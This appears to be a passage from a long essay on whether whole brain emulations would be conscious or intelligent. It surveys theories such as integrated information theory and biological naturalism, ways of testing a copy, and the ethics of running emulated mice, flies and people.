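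Mandelbaum thinks this rescues functionalism but ruins the case for emulation. Copying was attractive because it would require less data and understanding. But the finer the relevant details, the more engineers would have to know and record, and if they needed every molecule, the project would be hopeless for the foreseeable future.

This is right about a project that copies only a connectome, but most participants in the 2007 workshop already expected to need more than that. A model that tracked neurotransmitter concentrations would be a subneural copy. It would take a great deal of computing power, but it isn't obviously hopeless. Subneural functionalism doesn't have to conflict with non-organicism, although Mandelbaum says it does. Engineers would need to understand smaller parts, and many more kinds of them, but they still might not need to understand the whole brain. They would, however,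 lose most of the saving in effort that made the assumption attractive.

These objections don't undermine Mandelbaum's main conclusion that the prospects of copying a mind depend on one's theory of consciousness. The biological theory could be true of experience but false of beliefs, in which case an emulation might share the original's beliefs but not its experience. Mandelbaum doubts, however, that the two would separate so neatly.

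### Two circuits that do the same thing

Integrated information theory (IIT), which isn't among Mandelbaum's three theories, gives a different reason to doubt that an emulation would be conscious. Under IIT, silicon could be conscious, but an ordinary computer could not be conscious by running the right program. Scientific American describes IIT and global workspace theory as two dominant theories of consciousness that reach opposite conclusions about engineered systems.

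IIT starts with axioms about what every experience is like, such as that it is unified, and derives what a physical system would need to have experiences. Its measure, Φ ("phi"), reflects how far the system's parts form a single causal whole. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that causal power in IIT depends on the physical connections, regardless of what a program does at a higher level.

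*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies integrated information theory (IIT) to circuits of simple on/off units. One circuit is a basic computer with a stored program that simulates another circuit. The two are functionally equivalent, but according to IIT they don't have the same experience.

A much smaller pair of circuits shows how this could happen. Each circuit has two switches and a lamp, and changes once a second. In the first, switch A takes B's previous setting, and B takes the opposite of A's previous setting. In the second, switch D reverses every time, and switch C reverses only if D was on.

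| Second | First circuit (A, B) | Second circuit (C, D) | Lamp on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off, off | off, off | off |
| 2 | off, on | off, on | off |
| 3 | on, on | on, off | off |
| 4 | on, off | on, on | on |

Both circuits then return to the start. Their states correspond one to one and follow the same sequence, so each circuit emulates the other under Sandberg and Bostrom's wording.

According to IIT, a circuit counts as a single whole, with a Φ above zero, if there is no way to divide it in two and cut the influence of one part on the other without making a difference. The first circuit meets this condition because A and B depend on each other. The second doesn't, because D doesn't depend on C, so cutting the influence of C on D would change nothing. IIT implies that even the first pair of switches has a minute amount of experience, which many people would consider a reason to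 doubt the theory.

*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) applies this reasoning to real computers. A physical computer would probably divide into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, even if it was running a perfect emulation of your brain. But a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Under IIT, engineers trying to reproduce consciousness would therefore have to copy the brain's pattern of physical influences in the hardware itself, perhaps by giving every model neuron its own circuit and wiring the circuits together as in the brain.

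The two circuits are consistent with Chalmers's principle, because he defines organisation by how the parts depend on one another, and C and D don't depend on each other as A and B do. Chalmers and supporters of IIT disagree about an ordinary computer, which has no separate chip for each neuron. It stores a number for each one, and a processor updates the numbers in turn. Chalmers thinks the stored numbers can count as the parts. He extends his replacement argument to a single tiny person who does the work of every neuron and keeps track of their states on paper. If the marks on the paper preserve the brain's causal organisation, he says, the system will have the brain's experiences. A supporter of IIT would reply that the marks don't affect one another directly, because each change is made by the person moving between them.

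Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, uses variations on gradual replacement to criticise this side of IIT. Suppose surgeons have replaced all of someone's neurons with separate chips, wired just as the neurons were. According to IIT, the person could still be fully conscious. If technicians then transferred the chips' work, one by one, to a single fast processor, the person's consciousness would have to disappear at some point, even though the person would go on describing the view from the window. A supporter of IIT faces the same problem here as in Joe's case, and needs one of the same answers. Shanahan thinks IIT and functionalism both have something to offer, and isn't trying to refute IIT outright or defend functionalism.

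### Simulated storms

The neuroscientist Anil Seth departs further than IIT does from the idea that consciousness comes from computing. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he defends the view that consciousness depends on our nature as living things. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), he argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. He accepts that existing AI systems are arguably intelligent in some ways, so he isn't denying that a machine could do what we do.

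People who doubt that a simulated brain could be conscious often point out that a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply to this argument and to biological naturalism more generally. They agree that a weather model contains no rain, only numbers that a programmer interprets as rainfall. But some things do survive simulation, since a program that emulates an adding machine really adds. The storm argument therefore works only if consciousness is more like rain than like addition, and calling something a simulation doesn't show which of the two consciousness resembles.

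Kanai and Ma don't think matching behaviour is enough. In earlier work, they treated two internal states as the same if the system would give the same outputs from either, whatever inputs came next. By that standard, an enormous table of stored answers would have the same structure as a brain that behaved identically.

They now also require a copy to match the brain's internal mechanisms. If disturbing one part of the brain would change another part, the corresponding disturbance in the copy must have the corresponding effect. The states involved must also have real effects inside the machine, and not just be labels that an observer has chosen. If consciousness depends on this kind of structure, any system with that structure is conscious, even one that people call a simulation. Anyone who denies that such a copy is conscious should be able to say which structure is missing.

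This is a fair challenge to someone who argues only from the storm analogy. It is less effective against IIT, which specifies what is missing. Kanai and Ma also acknowledge that their conclusion is conditional. If consciousness depends on metabolism, electromagnetic fields or some other physical property that isn't a computation, a digital copy may lack consciousness. Seth could therefore accept everything Kanai and Ma prove and still reject the condition.

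Biological naturalism also makes the replacement arguments harder to apply. These arguments rely on imagining a chip that does everything a neuron does. A living neuron uses energy, repairs itself and exchanges chemicals with its neighbours, and if enough of this affects how it signals, perhaps only another living cell could replace it exactly. Mogensen points out that the principle of organisational invariance is consistent with this. The principle implies that a silicon copy with the brain's organisation would have the same conscious experiences, but it doesn't imply that such a copy could exist. It could therefore be true without helping anyone build a conscious emulation.

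For engineers, the weakness of Seth's view is that "life" covers many processes. A copy might need all of them to be conscious, or only one, and if it needed only one, engineers might find an artificial substitute for it. Mandelbaum similarly calls the biological theory extremely underspecified.

### What each theory asks of a copy

The theories differ most in practice over when engineers would have to make a choice that depended on them.

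| View | What a copy must preserve | Could an ordinary computer have it? | When engineers would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-order theories | Thoughts about other mental states | Yes | Before claiming success |
| Global workspace theory | Wide availability of information within the system | Yes | Before claiming success |
| Organisational invariance | The way the parts depend on one another | Yes, if stored numbers count as parts | Before claiming success |
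| Subneural functionalism | Organisation at some level below the neuron | In principle, but perhaps at enormous cost | Before choosing the level of detail |
| IIT | The pattern of physical influences in the hardware | No | Before choosing the hardware |
| Searle's view | The brain's causal powers, which he doesn't identify | Not just by running a program | Before deciding to use a program |
| The biological theory | Specific neural machinery | No | Before deciding to use a computer |
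| Seth's biological naturalism | Something about being alive | Probably not | Before deciding to use a computer |

Engineers would not strictly need to know about IIT to satisfy it, since they might happen to choose suitable hardware. But the requirement is specific to the computer's physical layout, so they shouldn't rely on meeting it by chance.

If one of the first three views in the table is true, engineers could make a conscious copy without knowing which one is true. Under the other views, the theory affects what they should build.

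A cautious team could avoid some of these choices by building a system that meets the requirements of several theories. A detailed model with a separate physical circuit for each neuron might do this for the first three views and IIT. It would be far more expensive than software on ordinary chips, and it still wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks consciousness needs living cells.

The experts could take a long time to agree. *AI and Consciousness* reports that in 2023 Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25%, while in 2025 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that AI systems were already conscious. A team could scan a brain in the meantime and choose the hardware later, but the scan would destroy the brain. If consciousness turned out to depend on a molecule the team hadn't recorded, they couldn't scan the brain again to record it.

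## Could a copy be intelligent if it were not conscious?

A team that couldn't settle on a theory of consciousness might decide to aim only for intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom appear to allow this, writing that an emulation good enough to fill a social role, such as a job, doesn't seem to depend on any strong metaphysical assumptions. In the most complete emulation of this kind, people who knew the original well couldn't tell from the answers whether they were talking to the person or the copy. Only a mind emulation, which would have experiences like the original's, also depends on multiple realizability.

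The claim about social roles is nearly right, but the project still has to assume that a computer can calculate everything that affects what a brain does, which Penrose, for one, would deny. That assumption concerns the causes of behaviour, so a copy that behaved correctly would be evidence for it. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity“ tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a detailed enough simulation of one person's brain couldn't behave indistinguishably from the original.

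### Mandelbaum's argument from motivation

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum argues against separating intelligence from consciousness in this way. The target is a plan to make huge numbers of cheap human-level copies and set them to work on creating superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond our own. Suppose the biological theory is true of experience but not of the rest of the mind, so that the copies feel nothing. The objection then goes as follows:

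1. The copies are useful only if they do something. Nobody will have designed them to pursue a particular goal, since copying was supposed to avoid that work, so they need motives of their own.
2. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. A copy that feels nothing may therefore have no desires or motives, and won't act on its own.
3. On many theories, part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with desires to cause action. A copy without desires may therefore have no beliefs either.
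4. Thinking starts from beliefs. A copy without any would have nothing to reason from, and no desire to go to the trouble.

Mandelbaum also gives a more direct argument for the third step. Evidence against our beliefs hurts, and people often respond by becoming more confident in the challenged belief. Some theorists think that responding this way is part of what it is to have a belief. If they are right, a creature that could not feel hurt would have no beliefs.

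The copies might then be "giant calculators" that their owners didn't understand or know how to control. To get them to do anything, researchers would have to study the brain in finer detail. Mandelbaum concedes in a footnote that an agent might be intelligent without beliefs or desires, but thinks that having them makes intelligence likely.

### What an unfeeling copy would do

Hanson replied in a blog post, *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, that an emulation by definition behaves as the original would in the same situation, so an employer could train, instruct, reward and monitor it like anyone else. He argued that employers already manage their staff without knowing whether their motives are real or fake.

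A former student of Mandelbaum's objected in the comments that Hanson had misread the paper. The student said Mandelbaum was discussing copies of a connectome alone and expected them to behave differently from the original. Mandelbaum does give an example of a visible difference, asking whether a copy could be you if it was "a sickly sloth" and you were bursting with energy.

The argument depends greatly on which kind of copy it is about. As a crude model, suppose a person starts work on a problem if the expected reward times their drive exceeds the effort. The expected reward is 10, the effort is 5, and a chemical in the brain sets the drive at 0.8.

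| | Drive | Reward × drive | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original brain | 0.8 | 8 | 5 | Starts work |
| Copy that includes the chemical's effects | 0.8 | 8 | 5 | Starts work |
| Copy of the wiring alone | 0 | 0 | 5 | Sits still |

The first copy starts work whether or not it feels anything. If a feeling of wanting helps get the original person out of a chair, it must do so by changing the drive, the expected reward or some other cause of behaviour, and a copy that matches every cause of behaviour will match that one too. The exception would be a feeling that moved neurons in a way no model could represent. The model would then be missing a cause of behaviour, and the copy would sooner or later behave wrongly.

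The second copy sits still, as Mandelbaum fears, but because it lacks a chemical, not because it lacks consciousness. Its makers can also see that something is wrong. Most supporters don't propose this kind of copy. Hanson says that in three decades of discussions, nearly everyone has expected that a map of the connections would not be enough.

Smaller errors would be harder to notice. A copy with a drive of 0.7 would still start work on this problem, because 7 is more than 5, and would differ from the original only on tasks where the effort was between 7 and 8. An employer might never notice that the copy gave up slightly too easily, but a spouse might.

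Mandelbaum accepts that cars and calculators do things without being motivated, but argues that they do so only because motivated people design and use them. On this view, even Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips must either want to do so or have been given that function. But a system that has a function doesn't also need to want anything. Evolution and a lifetime of learning gave the original brain its tendencies to look for food and finish a job, and a copy with the same mechanisms would have the same tendencies. The AI agents in the Remote Labor Index got their tendencies from training, and a client can use their work without knowing whether they feel anything.

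The objection therefore doesn't show that an unconscious copy couldn't do useful work. Hanson does accept another of Mandelbaum's points, that a copy without consciousness wouldn't make anyone immortal. An argument limited to intelligence can therefore still support putting copies to work, but it can't support the hope of surviving as one.

### Whether it would believe anything

An unconscious copy might say that there is coffee in the cupboard, walk over and open it. Philosophers disagree about whether it would *believe* the coffee was there. A belief has intentionality, which means that it is about something.

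The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three versions of the view that this "aboutness" comes from experience. The strong version holds that every mental state that is about something is made up of experience. The moderate version, which is more popular, accepts other such states if they get their aboutness at least partly from experience. The weak version claims only that some states get their aboutness from experience, so it allows for unconscious thought.

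One argument for these views uses an example from Kripke, an invented operation called "quus" that gives the same answers as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Someone who has only added smaller numbers has behaved just like someone who means quus. Supporters argue that nothing about the person's brain, surroundings or limited dispositions settles which operation the person means, but that experience can, because thinking of one feels different from thinking of the other.

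The argument depends on two controversial claims. The first is that such abstract thoughts have their own distinctive feel, beyond any words or images that come with them. The second is that all the physical facts together do not determine what these thoughts mean. Anyone who thinks the mind is physical has good reason to deny the second claim.

Supporters also have to explain beliefs that a person holds but isn't thinking about. Five minutes ago you presumably believed that monkeys like bananas, but you weren't experiencing anything to do with monkeys. Searle says that such a belief is a disposition to have conscious thoughts. Uriah Kriegel says that such a state is about whatever a perfectly rational and well-informed interpreter would take it to be about. These answers have different consequences for a copy that behaves perfectly but has no experiences.

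| View | What makes a belief about something | Would the copy have beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong phenomenal intentionality | Experience itself | No |
| Searle's version | A disposition to have conscious thoughts | No |
| Kriegel's version | What an ideal interpreter would attribute | Possibly, because the experience can be the interpreter's |
| Tracking theories | Causal or historical links to things in the world | Yes, if it has the right links |
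| Conceptual role theories | Relations to other mental states, and sometimes to the world | Yes |

The copy would find the coffee as reliably as the original, but on the first two views it would have no thoughts about coffee. On the last two, its thoughts about coffee could be as genuine as the original's.

If intelligence is the ability to behave intelligently, as Chalmers stipulates, engineers can ignore this dispute. But if it also requires understanding what one says, we can't tell whether an unconscious copy is intelligent without a theory of what makes a thought be about something, and copying a brain doesn't provide that theory.

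### Where the copied system ends

Everything so far assumes that the brain is the thing to copy. Supporters of the embodied mind think the body takes part in thinking, so they count walking, for instance, as a form of cognition and not just something cognition controls. Supporters of the extended mind also include some objects outside the body, such as a phone that someone relies on to remember things.

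Sandberg and Bostrom assume that accurate behaviour requires modelling the brain and only some parts of the body. They think an emulation would need a body in the long run, because people deprived of sensation or movement seem to develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. But the first emulations, they think, would need only an "adequate" body, which provides enough of the right information for the emulation to function, rather than a "convincing" one, which would feel almost exactly like the original.

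They expect either kind to need much less computation than the brain. They estimate that a detailed simulation of all the body's muscles would take about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a ten-thousandth of their estimate for simulating a brain with simple spiking neurons. The body also supplies the brain with hormones, nutrients and perhaps immune signals. They put the number of compounds in human metabolism at 2,000 to 2,500, and most of these don't change faster than once a second or so.

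Mandelbaum, who is otherwise sceptical about emulation, agrees with them here. If the embodied view is right, engineers have to give the copy senses, movements and objects to interact with. Anyone who could copy a whole brain would find this "a small roadblock at most".

That is a good reply if the body only has to send the brain the right signals. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, argue that it does much more. They ask what it would really take to keep a brain alive in a vat and give it normal experiences:

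- The brain needs a supply of blood, or something like it, that responds within each small region to what the neurons there are doing.
- What the brain needs at any moment depends on its own activity, so it has to help regulate the equipment that keeps it alive. Nobody could do this just by controlling the vat from outside.
- Signals to the optic nerve have to change whenever the brain tries to move its eyes. In practice, the brain would need working sense organs and limbs that it could control.

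By then, they say, the "vat" is a substitute body. Its functional organisation must be like a body's, though it needn't be made of flesh. They conclude that researchers can't explain consciousness by studying neurons separately from the body. On their "enactive" view, consciousness is a process by which a whole organism keeps itself alive and deals with its surroundings.

Block objects that this confuses what causes an experience with what the experience consists of. He thinks that if random movements of particles produced a bodiless brain in the right state, it would have the experience. Thompson and Cosmelli reply that a stomach outside a body isn't digesting, even if it goes through the same internal states as one that is. But digestion is something that happens to food, so a stomach can't do it alone. They assume that experience depends on the outside world in the same way, which Block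 denies.

Thompson and Cosmelli also accept that identical brain states might always come with identical experiences, even if nobody could separate a brain from its body. Their argument is therefore better evidence that a living brain needs something like a body than that the body is part of what is conscious. Some of the argument doesn't apply to software, since a model neuron can't run out of oxygen. But a supporter of the enactive view might see that as the problem, because a virtual body could send all the right signals without keeping anything alive.

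Functionalists can accept a milder version of the embodied view. Kanai and Ma say that if the organisation that matters includes the body, its surroundings and the timing of the exchanges between them, a copy must include these too, whether physical or virtual. This makes copying a larger task, and someone still has to decide whether these things are part of the organisation that matters.

In Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation, which has a state x and an input I, that decision determines what has to be emulated and what need only be simulated. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which discusses "embodied digital twins", takes x to be the state of the brain and body together, so the model stomach has to work as a stomach does, emptying gradually and releasing hormones. A modeller could instead take x to be the state of the brain alone and count signals from the body as part of I. A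 timer could then replace the stomach if it produced hunger signals at the right moments.

Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether an emulation should cover the entire body, but experiments could show how much of the body is needed to reproduce behaviour. For example, a team could replace the stomach with a timer and check whether the copy still ate, slept and lost its temper as the original did.

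Experiments can't always settle whether a copy is complete. Suppose a woman keeps all her appointments on her phone and remembers none of them. Engineers copy her brain perfectly but not the phone, and the copy misses a meeting. If her mind is entirely in her brain, the copy is faithful and behaved as she would have without her phone. If the phone is part of her mind, the engineers have left out part of her memory. People who hold either view can agree about what the copy did and why, so the engineers can't decide whether they have finished without taking a view on what her mind includes.

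## How could a copy's consciousness be tested, and how should the copy be treated meanwhile?

Suppose engineers finish a copy of a woman's brain and switch it on. The copy answers to her name and complains about her sister. Tests could show in detail how intelligent it is, but finding out whether it feels anything is much harder, because a faithful copy would probably give the same results whether or not it was conscious.

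### Tests of behaviour

The simplest test is whether a copy behaves like a member of its species. An emulated mouse should explore, sleep and learn its way around a maze. Learning the maze would be direct evidence of some intelligence by any ordinary standard. But behaving like a mouse doesn't show that the emulation is a copy of one particular mouse. To test that, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that people who know an animal should be able to recognise it from its emulation.

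The equivalent for a person is a personalised Turing test, in which people who knew the original try to tell the original's answers from the copy's. The scan would have destroyed the woman's brain, so the judges would have to compare the copy's answers with answers she recorded before the scan.

The test would need to be long. Suppose her husband sees 20 pairs of answers, one from her and one from the copy, and says which is hers. If he is only guessing, he has a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right, so a score that high would be good evidence that the copy was different. But if he can tell them apart slightly, and is right 60% of the time, he will get 15 or more right in only about 13% of such tests. A short test would usually miss a difference that he might notice after living with the copy for a few weeks.

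A copy that passed a long test with many questions about private matters would almost certainly have kept most of the original's memories and ability to reason. But the judges would see only its answers, and someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue would expect an unconscious copy to give the same answers.

### Tests of brain activity

Engineers can also check the activity that produces the copy's answers. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an individual emulation's activity should be more like the original brain's than any other brain's. A team could compare the copy's activity with brain recordings of the woman and 99 other people doing the same tasks, and see whose was closest. This might catch a copy that gave the right answers but produced them differently from her brain. But the standard is relative, so the best match out of 100 might still be a poor one.

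Brain activity also gives some evidence about consciousness, since it differs between people who are awake and people under anaesthetic. According to MacSurfer, Sandberg has suggested that if an emulation's activity was unlike a real brain's, or resembled a seizure, that would be evidence that it wasn't conscious. This is reasonable if consciousness depends on how the brain's activity is organised.

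Normal activity is weaker evidence that a copy is conscious. Researchers discovered which patterns go with consciousness by studying living brains, and those patterns might not indicate consciousness in a computer. A computer could even replay a recording of the woman's brain activity. The replay would match the original perfectly, but no part of it would cause any other part. To rule out a recording, the engineers would have to disturb the model and check that the effects spread as they would in a brain. Passing this test wouldn't show that the model felt anything.

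### Asking the copy

The engineers could ask the copy whether it is conscious. When the woman had toothache, signals from her tooth set off a long chain of events in her brain that ended with her saying "my tooth hurts". A copy that reproduces every step will say the same if it receives the same signals. It will also insist that the pain is real and take offence if anyone doubts it.

Probability theory shows why this doesn't help. The odds that the copy is conscious, after it says that it is, are

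odds before × (chance of saying so if conscious ÷ chance of saying so if not)

With a faithful copy, both chances are close to 100%, so the fraction is about 1 and the odds stay about the same. Someone who was 50% confident before asking should still be about 50% confident afterwards.

The copy's reports are still good evidence of how accurate it is. If the woman saw each day of the week in a different colour and told only her diary, a copy that described the same colours would have preserved something very specific about her. It would be more informative if the copy calmly said it felt nothing than if it said it had feelings, because the engineers would then know that they had failed to reproduce some cause of what the woman used to say.

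### What the roadmap would validate

Sandberg and Bostrom devote one page of their roadmap to validation. They compare neuroscience to early software development, when programmers mostly looked for errors after something had gone wrong. Neuroscientists usually test their data and procedures by repeating an experiment or investigating a surprising result. A project as large as whole brain emulation would need to build testing into every stage.

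One proposal is to test reconstruction software on simulated networks of neurons. A program called NETMORPH simulates the growth of neurons and produces a network whose every connection is known. Researchers can cut this network into virtual slices, have the software reconstruct it, and count how many connections the software gets wrong. They can't do this with a real brain because they have no independent record of its connections.

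Nobody could make a similar practice set for consciousness, because it would need systems known to be conscious and systems known not to be, and nobody can label the disputed cases.

The roadmap's other main proposal is to remove detail from a very accurate model until its higher-level activity changes. This has a similar limitation, because if experience disappeared before behaviour or large-scale brain activity changed, researchers would keep simplifying without noticing. The validation chapter sets out a sensible plan for finding out how much detail behaviour requires, but researchers would need a theory of consciousness to find out how much detail experience requires.

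### Is success evidence of a mind?

In their list of assumptions, Sandberg and Bostrom write that enough apparent success with brain emulation would be "persuasive evidence for multiple realizability", the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state. This is true of mental states that we define by what they do. If remembering a birthday just means storing the date and being able to use it, an emulation that did so would show that silicon can remember.

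Critics can object that using behaviour to test whether a copy is conscious is circular. The physicist Adrian Kent argues in *Replication Ethics* (2019) that even if an emulation reproduced all of human behaviour, it wouldn't follow that it was conscious unless one already held a functionalist view of consciousness. Anyone who counts human-like behaviour as proof of experience in different hardware has therefore assumed what the emulation was supposed to prove.

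The objection is mostly right, but success would still rule something out. Some people think consciousness affects the brain in a way that no program could reproduce, so they expect emulations to fail. Suppose an undecided observer starts with the following confidence in three views:

| View | Confidence before | Would a computer copy behave correctly? | Confidence after success |
|---|---|---|---|
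| An accurate copy would be conscious | 40% | Yes | 50% |
| An accurate copy would behave correctly without being conscious | 40% | Yes | 50% |
| No computer could copy the brain's behaviour, because consciousness affects it in ways that no program can reproduce | 20% | No | 0% |

The observer's confidence that the copy is conscious rises from 40% to 50%, so success is some evidence of consciousness. But the first two views were equally likely before the experiment and still are. Further successes, however impressive, wouldn't change this.

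Supporters can reply that nobody proves a theory of consciousness before deciding that their friends are conscious. I know that I am conscious and you are very like me, so you probably are too. An emulation is very like a person we already believed was conscious, so perhaps we should believe the same of it.

How well this reply works depends on which similarities matter. An old-fashioned light bulb glows because it is hot. Someone who had touched only one such bulb could reasonably expect another of the same make to be hot. An LED bulb might have the same shape and brightness but be much cooler, because it produces light differently. Other people are like the second old-fashioned bulb, since they share our biology as well as our behaviour.

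An emulation resembles a brain more closely than an LED resembles an old bulb, because it reproduces the brain's internal steps as well as its behaviour. But it does so in a different material, and the dispute is about whether the material matters. An emulation's likeness to a conscious original should therefore raise our confidence that it is conscious in proportion to how plausible we already find functionalism, the view that the material doesn't matter. This likeness is weaker evidence than likeness between people, but much better than no evidence.

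### Mimicry and copying

Two systems can also resemble each other for different reasons. Many hoverflies have a wasp's black and yellow stripes but no sting. They evolved the stripes because birds avoid striped insects, so the stripes are no evidence of a sting.

Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober apply this idea to machines in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness* (2024). They would normally assume that aliens with sophisticated behavior were conscious, since it would be strange if humans were the only such creatures with experience. They don't extend this assumption to machines designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness. If a chatbot says it is lonely, for example, its words give us little reason to think it is, though they don't rule it out.

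This is why copying a mechanism differs from imitating its output. Nobody would have trained the woman's copy to talk about pain, or designed the screams of a neuron-by-neuron copy. The mimicry argument therefore gives no special reason to distrust the woman's copy, although the copy might lack some biological property that consciousness requires.

A project might involve both copying and imitation. If engineers filled gaps in their scan by adjusting the model until it talked like recordings of the woman, they would be training it to describe feelings. They could partly avoid this by leaving out every recording in which she discussed her experiences. Anything the copy then said about such experiences would have to come from the rest of the model.

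The virtual flies also combine copied and trained parts. Trained controllers give Eon Systems' fly its natural gait, so the gait isn't evidence of anything in the copied brain. The same is true of the digital sphinx. Grooming is slightly different because, although imitation explains how the virtual legs move, the signal to start grooming passes through copied connections.

### Treating the copy like the original

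Researchers who can't test whether an emulated mouse has experiences still have to decide whether to do things to it that could hurt a real mouse, such as pinching its tail. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a "principle of analogy". According to the bioethics site BioEdge, this means presuming that an emulation may have whatever mental life the original had, and treating it with the same care. Under this principle, researchers who would give a real mouse an anaesthetic before an operation should do something equivalent for the emulated one.

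Sandberg's main reason is uncertainty. IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), which summarises a talk by Sandberg, says that we can't know whether an emulation is just numbers in a computer, so we should "rather be safe than sorry". This is more convincing for an emulation than for most software, because an emulation copies a brain that can suffer, which makes it a good candidate for suffering if any program can suffer. In a passage quoted in *Can software suffer?* (2014), Sandberg calls on the people who build such models to guard against suffering.

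Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes another reason: someone who pinches the simulated tail acts on the same cruel impulse as someone who pinches a real one. This would apply even if the emulation felt nothing. But it would also apply to shooting video game characters, which most people consider harmless, so it can't justify much protection by itself.

The principle is safe for emulated mice but bad for real ones, because it treats the two as equally likely to suffer. Emulated mice would be valuable partly because researchers could use them instead of real mice, and researchers would have less reason to switch if the rules for both were identical. Suppose they are 95% confident that a mouse can feel pain and 40% confident that a perfect emulation can. The expected number hurt in a painful experiment would then be 95 out of 100 real mice, or 40 out of 100 emulations. Researchers should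 therefore prefer the emulations, while still giving them an anaesthetic.

The law falls far short of Sandberg's principle. In the United Kingdom, according to *The Interests of Digital Minds*, every project that experiments on living vertebrates or cephalopods needs a licence. An emulated mouse presumably isn't a living vertebrate, so a laboratory might need a licence to experiment on a real mouse but not on its copy. Experiments on real fruit flies don't need a licence either, so treating an emulated fly exactly like a real one would give it very little protection.

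In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch starts from the evidence about each kind of system, calling something a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility that it can feel. He argues that this possibility is enough to justify precautions in proportion to the risk. By that standard, a good emulation of a mouse brain would have a strong claim to protection even without proof that it was conscious. The precautions could differ from those for a living mouse, which avoids one drawback of treating the two alike.

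A copy could be badly off even if it felt no pain. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, quotes Sandberg's observation that anyone with access to the computer could erase an emulation, alter its mind or secretly copy it. Chomanski compares this to a small child's dependence on adults, except that an emulated adult might remain this dependent for life and would never have agreed to it.

In one of Chomanski's thought experiments, a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child, but gives the person who accepts a device that can change the child's personality or kill the child. Accepting would be fine in a world where everyone could be trusted to act justly, but wrong in a world of sadists. Chomanski concludes that the ethics of making emulations depends largely on the institutions that protect them. He prefers competing institutions to a single central authority, because a person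 is less vulnerable if they can get what they need from several independent people. But it isn't obvious how this would work for software, because moving to a better host means making a copy there and erasing the old one.

### Copies that don't quite work

A good emulation could tell its makers that it was suffering. But they would probably have to build many bad ones first, and some of those might suffer without being able to show it. For example, an emulation might have working pain circuits but faulty connections to its virtual muscles, so that it felt agony but couldn't move. Chomanski reports that several philosophers have this worry about artificial minds in general. They fear that researchers might cause enormous suffering through an engineering error and not stop it because they hadn't noticed it.

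Sandberg's principle is hard to apply to a badly damaged copy, which may not resemble any animal. Seizure-like activity may be evidence that the copy isn't conscious and so can't suffer, but one part of it could be in chaos while another worked well enough to feel something. People sometimes remain aware during seizures that affect only part of the brain.

The roadmap's plan for validation would make the problem worse. To find out which of 20 biological details a model needs, researchers might run 20 damaged versions, each missing one detail. Testing every combination would take about a million versions. The researchers would be running each version because they didn't know what its missing parts did, so they could hardly be confident about how it felt.

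Thomas Metzinger would ban research that aims to create artificial consciousness, while John Basl suggests milder ways to reduce the risk of suffering. A ban on emulating worms would be hard to justify, because their nervous systems are simple and it is doubtful that worms themselves can suffer. Before running a whole mouse or human brain, a team could learn a lot from models of small pieces. It could also keep early runs short and leave out signals from injured tissue unless an experiment needed them. These precautions don't guarantee that a damaged copy won't suffer, but they are a small burden compared with finding out afterwards that it did.

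### Running the same life many times

Software is easy to duplicate, so any harm to a copy could happen many times. Kent asks what difference repetition makes. In Kent's example, engineers can emulate the whole life of a woman, Alice, in a simulated world pleasant enough to make her life worth living. They can run this emulation N times, either on many computers at once or on one computer repeatedly, or they can emulate N different people instead. Repeating Alice would be cheaper because it takes only one scan. Kent assumes for the sake of argument that the emulations are conscious. They are also isolated from outside influences, so every Alice has exactly the same thoughts.

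If the value of lives adds up, a thousand runs of Alice's life are worth a thousand times as much as one, but if it matters only that her life takes place at all, the other 999 runs add nothing.

The same choice arises for suffering. A laboratory would have no scientific reason to repeat a painful test exactly, because an identical program with identical inputs gives identical results. It would more likely vary the random noise and average a thousand slightly different runs. Kent's question also covers nearly identical lives, so it applies to these runs too.

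If near-identical suffering counted only once, stopping 999 of the 1,000 runs would do no good while the last one continued. That is hard to believe, even for someone who isn't sure that a thousand happy Alices are better than one, so a cautious laboratory should count every run.

### Is the virtual fly conscious?

These questions became less hypothetical in March 2026, when Andregg announced Eon's virtual fly. Andregg said that nobody knew what the fly experienced, but that Eon took the possibility that it had experiences seriously and was working to give it a rich environment. Andregg soon went further, saying in Robert Hart's article for The Verge, *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), that Eon and its academic collaborators think the fly is "conscious in a limited sense, it can smell, see, taste, etc." In September, after people had begun to worry that hobbyists were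 torturing virtual flies, Mineault wrote that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

Andregg and Mineault may mean different things by "consciousness", since neither defines it in these remarks. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, the technology writer Matt Webb (2026) defines "sentience" as the capacity to feel and "consciousness" as self-awareness, which is a higher standard.

| What "conscious" means | Is the virtual fly conscious? | What would settle it |
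|---|---|---|
| Detecting things and responding to them | Yes, to a small extent | Tests of behaviour |
| Having experiences, so that sugar tastes like something | Very doubtful | A theory of consciousness |
| Being aware of itself | Almost certainly not, and perhaps living flies aren't either | Evidence that it represents itself |

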